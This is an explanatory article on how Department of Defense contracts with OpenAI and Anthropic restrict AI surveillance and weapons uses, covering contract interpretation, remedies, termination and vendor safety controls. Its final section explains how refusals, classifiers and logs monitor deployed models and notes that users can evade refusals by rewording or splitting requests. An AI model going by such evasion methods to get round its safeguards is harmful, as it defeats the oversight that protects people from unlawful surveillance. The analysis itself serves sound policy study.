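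If this draft became law, the Department could no longer abolish the senior review by itself. A contract that forbids a use wherever "law" requires human control might then forbid more uses, even if neither party amended it. But the draft would not ban autonomous weapons. According to Liang, it largely endorses them and urges the Department to "maximize uses" of the technology. Putting the word "appropriate" in a statute would not define it, and the Department would still be the first to apply it. The draft also requires systems to comply with "Department of Defense policy", so part of the statute would depend on rules the Department can change.

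Enforcement could also be a problem. The draft relies on the Department's office for operational testing to make sure that systems work as intended, but the Department's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. The draft also does less about surveillance than about weapons, and Liang finds its protections against domestic surveillance less specific than those in the other Democratic senators' proposals.

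The House Armed Services Committee approved a less detailed version on 5 June. It tells the Department to update Directive 3000.09 and to consider many of the same issues, but it leaves more of the decisions to the Department, which would remain free to rewrite the directive again. The matter was still open on 22 October, when the Center for American Progress urged Congress, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, to put strong safeguards in the final bill.

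## Who bears the risk when the words are unclear

Even when both sides agree on which law applies, they can disagree about what the contract's words mean. OpenAI's agreement with the Department restricts "unconstrained" monitoring and "deliberate" tracking, but the published extracts define neither word. A court choosing between two readings applies rules in a set order, and one of the last puts the risk of unclear wording on the party that wrote it. The reading the court chooses affects how much a clause forbids, and can therefore affect whether the clause adds a constraint.

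### The order in which a court works

Judge Miller set out this order in *Bristol-Myers Squibb Co. v. United States*, a dispute over an HIV drug. In 1988 the government had licensed the drug to the company for a 5% royalty on sales covered by a "valid claim" of a licensed patent, but the contract did not define "valid claim." In 1999 the government demanded about $9.2 million more, for sales in countries where no patent had yet issued. The company argued that only an issued patent can contain a valid claim. The government replied that the contract's definition of "Licensed Patent(s)" included patent applications.

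A court starts with the ordinary meaning of the words. Both sides insisted that this meaning was plain and favored them, but a disagreement does not by itself make a contract ambiguous. A term is ambiguous only if it has at least two reasonable readings. The court also reads the contract as a whole and prefers a reading that gives every part some effect. Miller found the company's reading more natural but thought that each side's reading distorted some other part of the contract.

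If the text does not settle the matter, the court looks for evidence of what both parties intended, such as earlier drafts, the customs of the trade, and how the parties behaved before the dispute. In this case their behavior was no help, because the company had paid royalties on some sales in countries without a patent, and the government had taken nearly ten years to object.

A court turns to contra proferentem, the rule that it should read an unclear term against the party that drafted it, only when such evidence fails. Miller doubted that the rule would apply. The government's first draft of the royalty clause did not contain the words "valid claim", so the parties might have negotiated the wording. Finding out whether they had would take a trial, with witnesses recalling talks from more than a decade earlier. The judge suggested that the parties might prefer to settle.

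### When the drafter loses, and when it does not

Contra proferentem, the rule that unclear terms are read against the party that wrote them, usually helps contractors because the government usually writes its own contracts. The Federal Circuit applied the rule in *Metric Constructors v. NASA* (1999). Metric's $56.2 million contract to build a space station facility in Florida required new lamps "immediately prior to completion of the project". In December 1993, NASA deleted this requirement and deducted $132,570 from the price.

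NASA had calculated the deduction as if Metric would otherwise have replaced every bulb in the building, and the clause's wording seemed to support that. But the court also considered evidence of trade practice. Metric's president and project manager had 45 years of experience between them, and neither had ever seen a demand to replace all the bulbs in a new building. The court concluded that the clause contained a hidden ambiguity and interpreted it against NASA.

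According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *73. Ambiguities*, an entry in its manual for government lawyers, the rule applies only if the party that did not draft the term relied on its own reading and that reading was reasonable. The ambiguity must also be "latent", meaning not obvious. If it is "patent", or glaring, a contractor has to ask about it before bidding or else bear the risk.

*Doctrine of Contra Proferentum in Contract Interpretation Disputes* (Rawat, 2026) describes a contractor that met these conditions. The Army Corps of Engineers ordered a cooling-tower upgrade at an air force base in Alabama, and its specifications reserved certain work for an unnamed specialist firm. The contractor assumed the government would pay the specialist and left the work out of its price. In 2023 a contract appeals board agreed that this was the most natural reading. It added that even if the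 text were ambiguous, the government would lose, because it could easily have made its meaning clear.

Korte Construction's $72.8 million contract at an Oklahoma air force base required it to extend the "base wide chilled water" piping to a new hangar, but the base had no such system. When the Army later removed the piping from the contract and took back $493,639, Korte argued that the contract had never required the piping. In *Korte Construction Co. v. Secretary of the Army*, Judge Linn (2026) rejected this reading as unreasonable, mainly because it gave the words about piping no effect. He added that any ambiguity was obvious and that Korte had known about it. Korte had itself called the requirement "obviously the product of a scrivener's mistake", which it noticed while working out its price, and it should have asked the Army about it then.

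Different rules apply when both parties negotiate the text. In 1954 the Consumers Ice Company leased 8.55 acres in California to the Army for a missile-defense radar, for one dollar a year. The lease was not to extend "beyond June 30, 1964, or as long as required for Anti-aircraft purposes". In 1969 the company told the Army to leave, but the Army replied that it still needed the land.

Judge Bennett, who decided the case for the Court of Claims in 1973, noted that the clause had been typed into a standard government form, apparently after the two sides had negotiated it, so contra proferentem did not apply. Nor could the court blame either side for failing to ask what the clause meant, since that duty is the counterpart of that rule. The court looked instead for the more reasonable reading in the circumstances and chose the company's, under which the lease ended in 1964 at the latest. It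 thought that no sensible owner would hand over land indefinitely for a dollar a year, and that the Army's reading left the date with almost no purpose.

### Whose draft is an AI contract?

Suppose a federal agency buys ChatGPT on OpenAI's ordinary terms, which ban "weapons development, procurement, or use", and uses it to plan a purchase of spare rifle parts. OpenAI thinks the parts count as weapons, and the agency disagrees. If both readings are reasonable and no other evidence settles the question, a court would probably adopt the agency's reading because OpenAI wrote the policy. Vague wording in a vendor's own standard policy therefore tends to narrow what the policy bans. The agency could lose this advantage if it noticed the ambiguity before buying and didn't ask about it, although the leading cases on the duty to ask concern contractors, not government buyers.

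The government can be the drafter of an "any lawful use" clause. Hegseth's January memorandum ordered such language into every Department contract for AI services. A vendor that could not negotiate the wording could ask a court to resolve any ambiguity against the Department. For example, it may be unclear whether a use is "lawful" when it violates a Department directive but no statute. A drone unit that skipped a test required only by the directive would have permission to use the AI under the Department's reading but not the vendor's.

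Contra proferentem applies to words the parties put in the contract, so the vendor could not use it to have a court read the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) against the Department. The public argument of early 2026 also drew attention to the contract's wording, and a vendor that signs the same language after reading that argument can hardly claim that the problems were hidden. Under the rule that defeated Korte, the vendor should ask about them before it signs.

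OpenAI's March amendment looks more like the clause in the ice company's lease. OpenAI states that it and the Department "worked together to add additional language", so a court would probably treat that language as negotiated and not read unclear parts against either side. This also protects OpenAI, which asked for the sentence on purchased data. If a court found that OpenAI alone had written that sentence, it might read the unclear parts against OpenAI.

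Evidence of intent then becomes more important. On the day OpenAI announced the amendment, it published its reading that its tools "will not be used to conduct domestic surveillance of U.S. persons". This is good evidence of what OpenAI believed, but weaker evidence of what the Department agreed to, even if the Department never objected. In February 1964 the Army wrote to the ice company that it needed the land "for an indefinite period" and received no answer. Bennett refused to infer from this silence that the company shared the Army's reading.

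Years of conduct would carry more weight than an unanswered letter. OpenAI says its cleared staff are "in the loop". If they watched the Department run a certain kind of search for two years and did not object, the Department could argue that both sides had understood the contract to allow it.

### The disputed words

The opening words of the March amendment, "consistent with applicable laws", matter most because they determine whether its ban can add any constraint.

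Suppose a border security unit buys phone location records and uses the model to work out an American rancher's weekly routine. No law clearly forbids this. The unit may do it if the opening words limit the ban to unlawful surveillance, but not if they merely reinforce the ban. Tillipman leans towards the limiting reading.

The preference for giving every word some effect counted heavily against Korte. Here it mostly favors OpenAI, because the limiting reading gives the amendment's reference to purchased data almost no effect. The Department could answer that OpenAI's reading gives the list of statutes no effect, and that sentences beginning "for the avoidance of doubt" often repeat what is already there. OpenAI's point seems a little stronger, because drafters often cite statutes for reassurance but have less reason to single out a lawful practice in a ban that does not cover it.

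"Intentionally" is unclear in a different way, because people can know that something will happen without aiming at it. Suppose an analyst asks the model to profile everyone who has been near a foreign arms dealer in the past year, knowing that a few hundred of them will be Americans. If "intentionally" refers only to the analyst's purpose, the ban does not apply, because the target is the dealer. If it also covers results the analyst knows will follow, the ban applies to the Americans' profiles.

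Tillipman warns that the word "intentional" can make compliance depend on how an agency describes a task rather than on what the task does. Laperruque adds that surveillance of Americans under Executive Order 12333 generally rests on the premise that it is incidental. Section 702 of FISA also depends on intent, since it forbids agencies to intentionally target people known to be in the United States. Trade practice helped the contractor in *Metric Constructors*, but here it would help the Department, whose lawyers could show that "intentional" has long meant "aimed at" in intelligence work. OpenAI could have avoided the problem by defining domestic surveillance to include foreseeable incidental results. Tillipman suggests either such a definition or procedures that treat those results as events requiring special handling.

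The amendment's first sentence uses "intentionally" and its second uses "deliberate", and a court may well give the two words the same meaning. But their meanings could differ when the model acts with little supervision. Suppose an officer tells it to watch for threats to a base, and the model, without further instructions, follows one American's movements for a week. This falls outside the second sentence if tracking is deliberate only when a person decides to track someone, but inside it if "deliberate" just excludes accidents, because the model singled out one person and kept following them. The Department's stronger argument is that a ban on how people use a system should depend on what people decide. OpenAI can reply that the second sentence does not limit the ban to deliberate tracking, and that an officer who leaves such a system running has made a decision about it.

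In the February text, "unconstrained" monitoring could mean monitoring under no rules or monitoring without serious limits. Laperruque imagines the military using OpenAI's tools to run threat assessments when it deploys to American cities. Suppose the military scores every resident of a city from purchased browsing records, under a two-page procedure that requires an officer's signature. Under the first reading, the procedure is enough to make this monitoring constrained. Under the second, it isn't enough if serious limits have to narrow whom the military watches or why. The second reading, which bans more, is more plausible because the Department has procedures for nearly everything, and a ban that any procedure could satisfy would rarely forbid anything. But the same sentence ends "as consistent with these authorities", which probably limits even the broader ban to what those authorities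 forbid.

The February permission also requires uses to be consistent with "operational requirements". A headquarters office might have the model summarize every published criticism of a general, which is lawful but hard to connect to any operation. The office may be exceeding the permission if the phrase sets a standard that a court can apply, but if the Department decides what its operations require, the office only needs a superior to say that the summary is useful.

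The ice company's lease is a close parallel. The company wanted the court to rule on whether the Army needed the land, but the court refused to judge tactical military requirements. It then rejected the reading that would have let the Army's view of its own needs fix the length of the lease. OpenAI could use the court's reasons for rejecting that reading, but its position is weaker than the company's. The court could fall back on a date in the lease, while the sentence in OpenAI's agreement has no equally definite alternative. The one-dollar rent also made it hard to believe that the owner had given the Army so much discretion, whereas a vendor with an award worth up to $200 million may well have sold that discretion.

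### Who reads the law first, and who reads it last

These rules describe what a court would do, but Tillipman pointed out that the Department interprets the contract first, and a court may not rule until long after the AI has been used. The two sides may agree today on where FISA applies, but in her account that agreement lasts only until the government changes its interpretation. She thinks the Department accepted OpenAI's structure partly because it removed the risk of a vendor disabling the model during an operation.

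In the cases above, the delay lasted years. NASA took its deduction from Metric in December 1993, and the Federal Circuit ruled in March 1999. Korte waited from April 2021 to April 2026. The ice company told the Army to leave in 1969 and won in 1973, with the radar still running on its land. Money could make up for most of this delay because the disputes were about light bulbs, pipes and rent, but it could not undo a search of Americans' records that had finished years earlier.

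Secrecy can prevent a dispute from starting, because a vendor needs to know what the customer did and which legal theory the customer relied on. A company supplying software in the early 2000s could not have challenged the Justice Department's secret surveillance memos, because it had never seen them. Laperruque asks how OpenAI will make sure the government's reading of the law is not a pretext. A contract could require the Department to show new legal opinions on surveillance to the vendor's cleared lawyers before acting on them, but the published extracts contain no such term.

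When a case does reach court, judges may defer to the government on national security. In May 2026, an appeals court held a hearing on the Department's decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Two of the three judges questioned whether they could second-guess Hegseth's judgment, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The third, Karen LeCraft Henderson, called the decision "a spectacular overreach".

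That hearing concerned a security judgment, and courts defer less on what a contract means. In Korte's case, the appeals judges interpreted the text afresh, though they gave "careful consideration" to the view of the specialist board below them. The ice company's case raised both kinds of question, and the court left military need to the Army but decided for itself what the lease meant. A vendor is better off with a restriction on "tracking a named person" than one on tracking "beyond what the mission requires", because a judge can check compliance with the first against a search log but would probably accept an officer's word on the second.

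### Should a company have a say?

The Department replies that someone has to interpret the law during an operation, and that a supplier should not be the one to do it. Sharon Swingle, a government lawyer, told the appeals court that Anthropic was effectively demanding "an operational veto" over lawful uses. Altman seems to accept much of this position. According to Tillipman, Altman told OpenAI's employees, "You do not get to make operational decisions."

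The Department's view has considerable merit. A commander cannot suspend an attack while lawyers in San Francisco study a directive, and those lawyers may lack the classified facts they would need.

But this argument is mainly about who decides during an operation, and it is weaker against a limit that both sides accept before the work begins. In Washington Technology, Tillipman points out that contractors restrict the government's use of their products all the time. Kelly Dunbar, Anthropic's lawyer, told the appeals judges that the company did not want to second-guess operational decisions and could not alter its tools without the military's permission. He said the government could choose not to buy the model if it did not meet the government's needs.

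A free-standing restriction does not by itself let the vendor interpret the words first either. If the Department had accepted Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance of Americans, its own officers would still have decided each day whether a task counted as mass surveillance, and Anthropic could not directly see what they did with Claude Gov. The difference would have appeared in court, where a judge applying Anthropic's ban would ask whether the Department had conducted mass surveillance. Under a clause tied to law, the judge would also have to ask whether the surveillance was illegal, and if the surveillance used purchased data, the answer may well be no.

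## What follows if the customer breaks the clause

Even if a judge finds that the Department used a model illegally, the vendor still has to show that the illegal use breached its contract. As Tillipman notes in Washington Technology, OpenAI generally could not sue over a violation of other people's Fourth Amendment rights, so a promise in its own agreement can give it a claim it would otherwise lack. Such a promise matters most for rules that no court would otherwise enforce. Executive Order 12333, for example, contains a standard disclaimer that it gives nobody rights against the government. If the Department promised OpenAI to comply with the order, OpenAI may be the only party that can bring a claim over a violation.

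### When a legal duty becomes a promise

Howard and Maretta Smithson, a farming couple, took out 15 loans from the Farmers Home Administration between 1972 and 1983. Their security agreements were "subject to" the agency's present and future regulations, wording the Federal Circuit later discussed in Northrop Grumman's case. They applied for another loan in January 1984. They alleged that a county official delayed the application by putting false figures in their farm plan. The agency approved $265,000 on 6 April, but by then the couple had given up 1,977 acres of leased land they had planned to farm that year. They sued for more than $2 million, arguing that the agency had violated its regulations and therefore their contract.

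The Federal Circuit ruled against the Smithsons in *Smithson v. U.S.* (1988). It read "subject to" as meaning only that a contract term contrary to a regulation would be invalid. The clause also referred to all of the agency's regulations, and the court doubted that the agency had meant to turn them all into promises. The Smithsons' remaining complaint, about official misconduct, was a tort claim (a claim for a civil wrong outside contract law), which the court where they had sued could not hear.

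When the Smithsons asked the Supreme Court to take their case, the government's lawyers conceded that a contract can bind an agency to its own regulations. The U.S. government's *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (1988) also discusses a 1948 case about farmland the Army used for a training camp. The Army had promised to restaple the fence wire after its troops crossed, but it did almost no repairs, and a court held the government liable. That promise described a particular job, while the Smithsons' clause only referred to a body of rules.

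The opening sentence of OpenAI's agreement, which permits lawful purposes "consistent with applicable law", is closer to the Smithsons' clause. It covers all law and does not clearly promise anything. If the Department breaks a law that the agreement does not name, OpenAI could argue that the use fell outside the permission, but it would struggle to identify a broken promise. The surveillance paragraph promises compliance with named laws, so it is closer to the promise about the fence. Tillipman's point about remedies therefore applies better to that paragraph than to a bare "any lawful use" clause.

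### Why the people affected cannot sue on the contract

A promise to OpenAI does not give the people under surveillance their own legal claim. Outsiders can enforce a contract only if the parties intended to give them that right, and when the government is a party, naming them as beneficiaries is usually not enough.

The leading case is about drug prices. A federal statute caps what manufacturers may charge public hospitals and clinics that serve the poor. Manufacturers join the program by signing the federal health department's standard agreement, which repeats the cap. Santa Clara County in California, which ran several such facilities, sued Astra and eight other companies for overcharging. The statute gave the county no right to sue, so the county relied on the agreements, which named facilities like its own. The county had some reason not to leave enforcement to the government, because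 the health department's inspector general had estimated that facilities overpaid by $3.9 million in June 2005 alone.

The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the county, without dissent, in *Astra USA, Inc. v. Santa Clara County* (2011). The Court wrote that the agreements "simply incorporate statutory obligations", so a suit to enforce them amounted to a suit to enforce the statute, and Congress had not allowed such suits. Congress had also barred the health department from disclosing the price data the county would have needed to prove an overcharge, which the Court took as another sign that Congress had not expected these suits.

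If the contract only repeats existing law, a person whom the Department tracked with OpenAI's model would face much the same argument. The argument would be weaker if the March amendment bans some tracking that the law allows, because the Court noted that the county had not relied on any duty "arising only from" the agreements. But the person would still have to show that OpenAI and the Department meant to let outsiders sue, and nothing in the published text suggests that they did. The Court left open whether an agency may authorize such suits in a contract, but the Department is unlikely to do so, since it insisted on being allowed every lawful use.

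Only the vendor can enforce the contract, but people who discover unlawful surveillance can still sue under the Constitution or, in some cases, a surveillance statute.

### A dispute under a standard procurement contract

The Contract Disputes Act of 1978 sets the procedure for disputes over ordinary federal contracts, and a standard Disputes clause writes it into the contract (Defense Acquisition Magazine, 2025). The vendor must first send a written claim within six years to the contracting officer, who manages the contract for the agency. If the claim is for more than $100,000, the vendor must also certify that it is making the claim in good faith and that the amount is accurate.

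The contracting officer, a government employee, then makes the first ruling on whether the government broke the contract and owes anything. For large claims, the officer has 60 days to decide or to name a date for the decision. *Subpart 5333.2* of the Air Force's rules requires the officer to consult the service's own lawyers before deciding.

A vendor that loses at this stage can appeal to a board of contract appeals within 90 days. It can instead sue, generally within a year, in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears money claims against the US government, according to Dorsey & Whitney's *Contract and Grant Terminations* (2025). Either side can then take the case to the Federal Circuit.

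The vendor usually has to keep working while a dispute is being resolved. The ordinary Disputes clause imposes this duty for disputes "arising under" the contract, meaning those that another clause can settle, such as a disagreement over the price of extra work. A stronger version also covers disputes that relate to the contract, including a claim that the government broke it. The defense procurement rule *233.215 Contract clauses* requires the stronger version for purchases such as missile systems, and for any contract where the contracting officer determines that continued performance is "vital to the national security". An officer could easily decide this about a model on classified networks. If the vendor then switched the model off in protest, it would itself be in breach.

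A vendor that wins a standard breach case in the Court of Federal Claims gets money. Columbia Law School's *Court of Federal Claims* (2025) explains that the court cannot order specific performance (making a party do what the contract requires) in such a case. The court therefore could not make the Department honor the surveillance clause or delete what a search had produced.

Damages may be small too, because contract damages generally compensate the party that sues for its own loss. When NASA deducted too much from Metric's price, Metric lost a known amount. But if the Department runs 500 forbidden searches and pays its bill on time, OpenAI loses almost nothing. The people whose records the Department searched suffer the harm, and they are not parties to the contract. OpenAI might claim that commercial customers left after the searches became public, but it would have to prove that they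 left for that reason and that the Department should have foreseen it. The parties could agree in advance on a sum for each breach, but courts generally enforce such a sum only if it is a reasonable estimate of the vendor's loss.

### What an other transaction agreement changes

OpenAI's contract is probably an other transaction agreement. Tillipman, citing the Department's own guide, notes that the Contract Disputes Act does not apply to such agreements. The parties may copy the act's procedure, write a different one or include none. They could let an outside arbitrator decide within a week, or leave the final decision to a senior Department official. The duty to keep performing is also negotiable. A vendor with a product the Department badly wants could get better remedies than the standard contract offers, but a vendor in a hurry could get worse ones, and OpenAI negotiated its agreement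 in a few days.

A vendor may still be able to go to court. Morrison Foerster's *Other Transactions vs. Procurement Contracts* (2025) describes a case in which a company called Spectre sought damages for breach of an other transaction agreement. The Court of Federal Claims treated the case much like any other contract dispute and rejected the claim without a trial in August 2025. Judging by its case number, the case was filed in 2016, so this took about nine years. That is even longer than the delays in the ordinary contract cases, though it is only one case. Spectre appealed, but both sides agreed to end the appeal in December 2025, according to the Federal Circuit's *Spectre Corp. v. United States* (2025).

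A developer whose model reaches the military through an integrator is in a weaker position. If an officer using Palantir's Maven system had broken Anthropic's usage policy, Anthropic's natural claim would have been against Palantir, because a subcontractor generally cannot bring a contract claim directly against the government. Palantir could in theory pursue the Department, but it would be suing a major customer to enforce another company's policy.

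### Termination

OpenAI names a different remedy in its announcement, writing that if the government violates the terms, "as with any contract, we could terminate it". Not every contract allows this, since a supplier bound by the stronger Disputes clause has to keep working while the two sides argue about the breach. OpenAI may be able to terminate its agreement if it negotiated that right.

The usefulness of this right depends on terms that OpenAI has not published. Contracts often require a party to give notice of a breach and then allow the other side a period, such as 30 days, to cure it. A customer can cure a late payment by paying, but a finished search is harder to cure. The Department could argue that stopping is enough. If the contract allowed that, the Department could break the clause for a few weeks at a time without ever giving OpenAI grounds to end the contract. A careful drafter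 would let OpenAI end the contract without a cure period for some breaches, or would count repeated breaches together.

Tillipman objects more broadly that termination "is not a substitute for governance". It withdraws the whole product and does nothing about a particular use while the contract is in force. By the time the vendor terminates, the use it objects to has already happened. Few companies would give up a large defense award over one unit's searches, and the Department knows this. The threat of termination could still deter a large or continuing breach, especially if the Department had no ready replacement.

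Some civilian contracts are easier for a vendor to leave. Mondaq's *And the OSCDAR Goes to the CDAcademy Awards* reports that contracts on the GSA's Schedule let either side cancel on 30 days' notice, so a vendor doesn't have to prove a breach. But the agency can cancel just as easily. In the case the article describes, a contract appeals board said it could neither reinstate a cancelled contract nor award damages, even if the government had cancelled it "indelicately".

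### When the military needs the product

The Department's dependence on a model gives the vendor leverage, but it also gives the government a reason to stop the vendor from leaving. By March 2026, Claude was proposing targets in the US campaign against Iran, according to a Washington Post report that Tillipman cites. The Post also reported that commanders relied on Claude so heavily that if Anthropic told them to stop using it, the administration would use "government powers" to keep it until a replacement was ready. Tillipman concludes that vendors may not be able to terminate their contracts in national security work.

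Hegseth had already mentioned one such power, the Defense Production Act. At the meeting on 24 February, he warned that he might use it to compel Anthropic to provide its services without the restrictions, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California. The act lets the government require companies to put defense orders first. Using it to remove restrictions from a product would go further, and Anthropic could have challenged that in court.

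Three days later Hegseth chose to exclude the company instead, but declared that Anthropic would keep serving the Department for up to six months. President Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic was not helpful during the phase-out. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help move the Department to another supplier, so the threats may have been unnecessary. Still, they suggest the government would not have let Anthropic leave on its own schedule.

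Anthropic also could not "access, alter, or shut down" Claude once it was running on the Department's systems, the court found. Ending the contract would have ended the Department's permission to use Claude but left it with a working copy. OpenAI's model runs in the cloud on a system the company says it controls, so cutting off access would at least be technically possible.

A vendor that sought an emergency court order to stop a disputed use during a war would probably struggle to get one. In April 2026 an appeals court refused to pause Anthropic's exclusion while the case went on. In its order, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*, the court weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's AI supply "during an active military conflict". Anthropic's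 claim was not for breach of contract, but a vendor trying to stop a disputed use would face a similar comparison.

Complaining about a breach is also risky for the vendor. In September the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), citing among its reasons a recent dispute over whether Anthropic's contractual prohibitions barred the use of Claude in a military operation overseas. The dispute had left the Department unsure whether the model would perform as needed. This was apparently the incident the district court describes, in which an unnamed Anthropic executive questioned a use of Claude while talking to a software supplier. Amodei later told the Department that the company had no objection, and the Department identified nothing Anthropic had done to stop the use. If such a mild question can count against a vendor, its lawyers will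 hesitate to send a formal notice of breach.

### One breach from start to finish

Suppose a unit guarding a military base buys phone location records and uses OpenAI's model to track 300 American protest organizers for two weeks. Assume that the March amendment bans this even where the law allows it. Assume also that the agreement lasts two years, includes the standard disputes procedure and gives the Department 30 days to cure a breach. The dates below are invented, but the five years from claim to final ruling is how long Korte waited.

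| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 | The unit starts following the organizers. |
| 14 | The tracking ends, and the base commander receives a report on all 300. |
| 60 | An OpenAI engineer with a security clearance notices what happened. |
| 75 | OpenAI sends a notice of breach. |
| 100 | The Department replies that the tracking was lawful and has stopped. |
| 105 | The cure period ends. |
| 150 | OpenAI claims $400,000, the cost of its investigation. |
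| 210 | The contracting officer rejects the claim. |
| 400 | OpenAI sues in the Court of Federal Claims. |
| 730 | The agreement expires. |
| About 1,975 | The courts reach a final ruling. |

OpenAI may have lost its right to terminate on day 105, because no tracking was left to stop. If it eventually wins, it recovers whatever part of the $400,000 the court accepts as a loss caused by the breach. The commander has had the report for more than five years, and the organizers may never learn it exists. If the amendment bans only unlawful tracking, OpenAI probably loses the case.

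In an other transaction agreement, the parties could write a remedy that works faster:

> The vendor may immediately suspend any use that it reasonably believes breaches this clause. A neutral person with the necessary clearance shall decide within ten days whether the use may resume. The customer shall delete all results of any use that the neutral person finds to be a breach.

Federal procurement rules already provide for such a person. *FAR Provisions Pertinent to ADR* defines a neutral as an impartial third party who helps resolve a dispute, and allows a government employee to serve if both sides agree. With this clause, the dispute over the organizers could have ended around day 70, with the report deleted. The clause would not have prevented the two weeks of tracking, because OpenAI did not know about the tracking until day 60.

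The Department would probably reject the first sentence, since it does not want a supplier to be able to interrupt an operation. It would have less reason to object to the other two, which let the use continue until the neutral person rules.

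## What technical controls add to the contract

In the example of the protest organizers, OpenAI learned of the tracking 46 days after it ended. A technical control might have blocked the first search. A vendor's technical controls on a deployed model make up its safety stack. Tillipman thinks OpenAI's stack may, on paper, be the most meaningful protection in its arrangement with the Department, because it could prevent a forbidden use, while a contract claim can be brought only after one has happened.

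A technical control can also limit the Department where the contract does not, because it doesn't depend on what the law forbids. If OpenAI's software blocks requests to trace the movements of named Americans, it blocks them even when no statute forbids the tracking. How much a control adds to the contract depends on what the software can detect and who controls it.

### What each control can detect

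A vendor can train a model to refuse certain requests, and the model keeps this tendency wherever it runs, even on a network the vendor cannot reach. According to the D.C. Circuit, Anthropic has blocked Claude from making biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. The company also trains Claude to follow a "constitution", a set of principles under which the model balances helpfulness against avoiding harm and respects values such as privacy. The consumer version of ChatGPT declined when The Intercept asked it to help prioritize targets for drone strikes.

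A model can respond only to the request and any documents or tools that come with it. Users can sometimes get around a refusal by rewording a request or splitting it into parts that look harmless.

A classifier is a separate program that reads requests and answers and estimates how likely each one is to fall into a category such as tracking a person. If the likelihood is high enough, the classifier can block the request or send it to a reviewer. When forbidden requests are rare, even an accurate classifier can flag mostly innocent ones. Suppose the Department sends a million requests a day, of which 100 involve forbidden tracking, and the classifier flags 95% of those but also 1% of the rest. It would flag 95 forbidden requests and about 10,000 innocent ones. Blocking them all would interrupt a lot of legitimate work, and a reviewer would have to read about a hundred flagged requests to find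 each forbidden one.

A log doesn't block requests, but it can reveal a pattern that no single request shows. One search for a phone's location might be an attempt to find a missing soldier, but a unit that looks up the same 300 phones every morning for two weeks is tracking people. OpenAI could also use a log as evidence for a breach claim, if it can read the log.

With cloud-only hosting, the model runs on central servers and the customer sends it requests over a network. This can let the vendor update classifiers, read logs or cut off access, which it cannot do once it has handed over a copy of the model. Hosting does not detect prohibited uses by itself.

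These controls detect types of content or patterns of activity. Recognizing an unlawful use usually takes a person who can ask who ordered it and why, and OpenAI's on-site staff might do that. The company's amended contract allows its engineers to work in "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands, according to The Intercept. But their job under that clause is to help government employees use the system, not to audit them. OpenAI also promises to keep cleared safety researchers "in the loop", but it does not explain in its announcement whether they approve requests, review logs or only give advice. A security clearance also restricts whom an engineer may tell, so an engineer who notices a breach may be unable to describe it to OpenAI's lawyers unless the lawyers are cleared too.

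### What Anthropic and OpenAI can see

The August 2026 summary-judgment ruling in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California) describes the controls on Claude Gov in detail. The table compares that account with what OpenAI has announced about its own classified deployment.

| | Claude Gov | OpenAI's classified deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Where the model runs | On the Department's systems | In the cloud only |
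| Monitoring | Records risk scores but cannot intervene | Classifiers that OpenAI runs and updates |
| What the vendor can see | Neither the prompts nor the risk scores | Enough to "independently verify" its red lines |
| Changes after deployment | None; Anthropic has to train a new model to replace the old one | OpenAI keeps "full discretion" over the safety stack |
| Vendor's power to shut it down | None | Not stated, though cloud hosting could allow it |

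The evidence about Claude Gov is much better. It comes largely from a declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, which the government did not rebut. Anthropic had a motive to understate its control, because the Department had accused it of being able to disable or alter Claude during a military operation. But the government had a strong reason to contradict Ramasamy in court, and it backed away from its claim that Anthropic had a "backdoor".

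OpenAI had the opposite motive, since it wanted to persuade the public that it controlled its model, and no court has tested its account. In March, The Intercept (2026) reported that OpenAI's Katrina Mulligan told a critic she was not "obligated to share contract language with you". The "System Oversight" section that the government blacked out may describe the controls. The district court's ruling quotes an internal memo, attributed to Amodei, that dismissed OpenAI's safety layer as "safety theater". The memo is also weak evidence, because Amodei reportedly wrote it hours after the Department dropped his company, as OpenAI was announcing its deal.

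On the first day of the war with Iran, an American airstrike killed 120 schoolchildren. When Bloomberg News asked Amodei whether the military had used Anthropic's tools in the strike, he said he did not know, according to The Intercept. If Anthropic cannot see the Department's prompts, it could not have found out from its own records. The risk scores could still help someone inside the government, such as an inspector general, but Anthropic would have to rely on the Department to report its own breaches.

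Anthropic has some control over the next version of Claude. The D.C. Circuit emphasized this in September when it said that the Department cannot use AI systems that "remain trapped in amber", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). At the May hearing, Judge Gregory Katsas said that AI three months later would be "totally different from the AI of today", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Anthropic could therefore train a future model to refuse more military requests.

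Training a new model to refuse certain tasks is a slow way to enforce a usage policy, and it does not stop a search that an analyst is running today. The Department and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before approving it, using prompts that imitate real work and comparing the answers with those of other models and people. If the tests covered the relevant tasks, they would probably expose new refusals, and the Department could keep using the old model for a while.

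### Why software cannot settle what is lawful

A classifier that recognizes every request to trace a phone still can't distinguish lawful requests from unlawful ones if their wording is identical. Suppose four users in the Department type, "List everywhere this phone has been since 1 March." A military investigator has a warrant for a soldier's phone, an officer overseas is following a foreign arms dealer, a sergeant wants to know where his ex-wife goes, and a planning unit is following an American activist with records it bought from a data broker. The first two uses are probably lawful, the sergeant's is not, and no court has settled whether the planning unit's purchase is lawful.

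To tell them apart, the software would need information on whose phone it is, whether that person is American, where the records came from, and what authority the user has. The Department could make users enter some of this, such as a warrant number. The software could check that the number exists, and perhaps that the warrant covers the right dates, but it would usually have to rely on what the user enters as the purpose.

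In the planning unit's case, the law itself is in dispute, so better information would not resolve it. Someone would have to choose which reading the software applies. If the vendor adopts the Department's reading, the control stops only what the Department already considers illegal, though that can still be useful against a rogue employee like the sergeant. If the vendor applies its own reading, it overrules the Department's lawyers in the middle of a task, which the Department is unwilling to accept.

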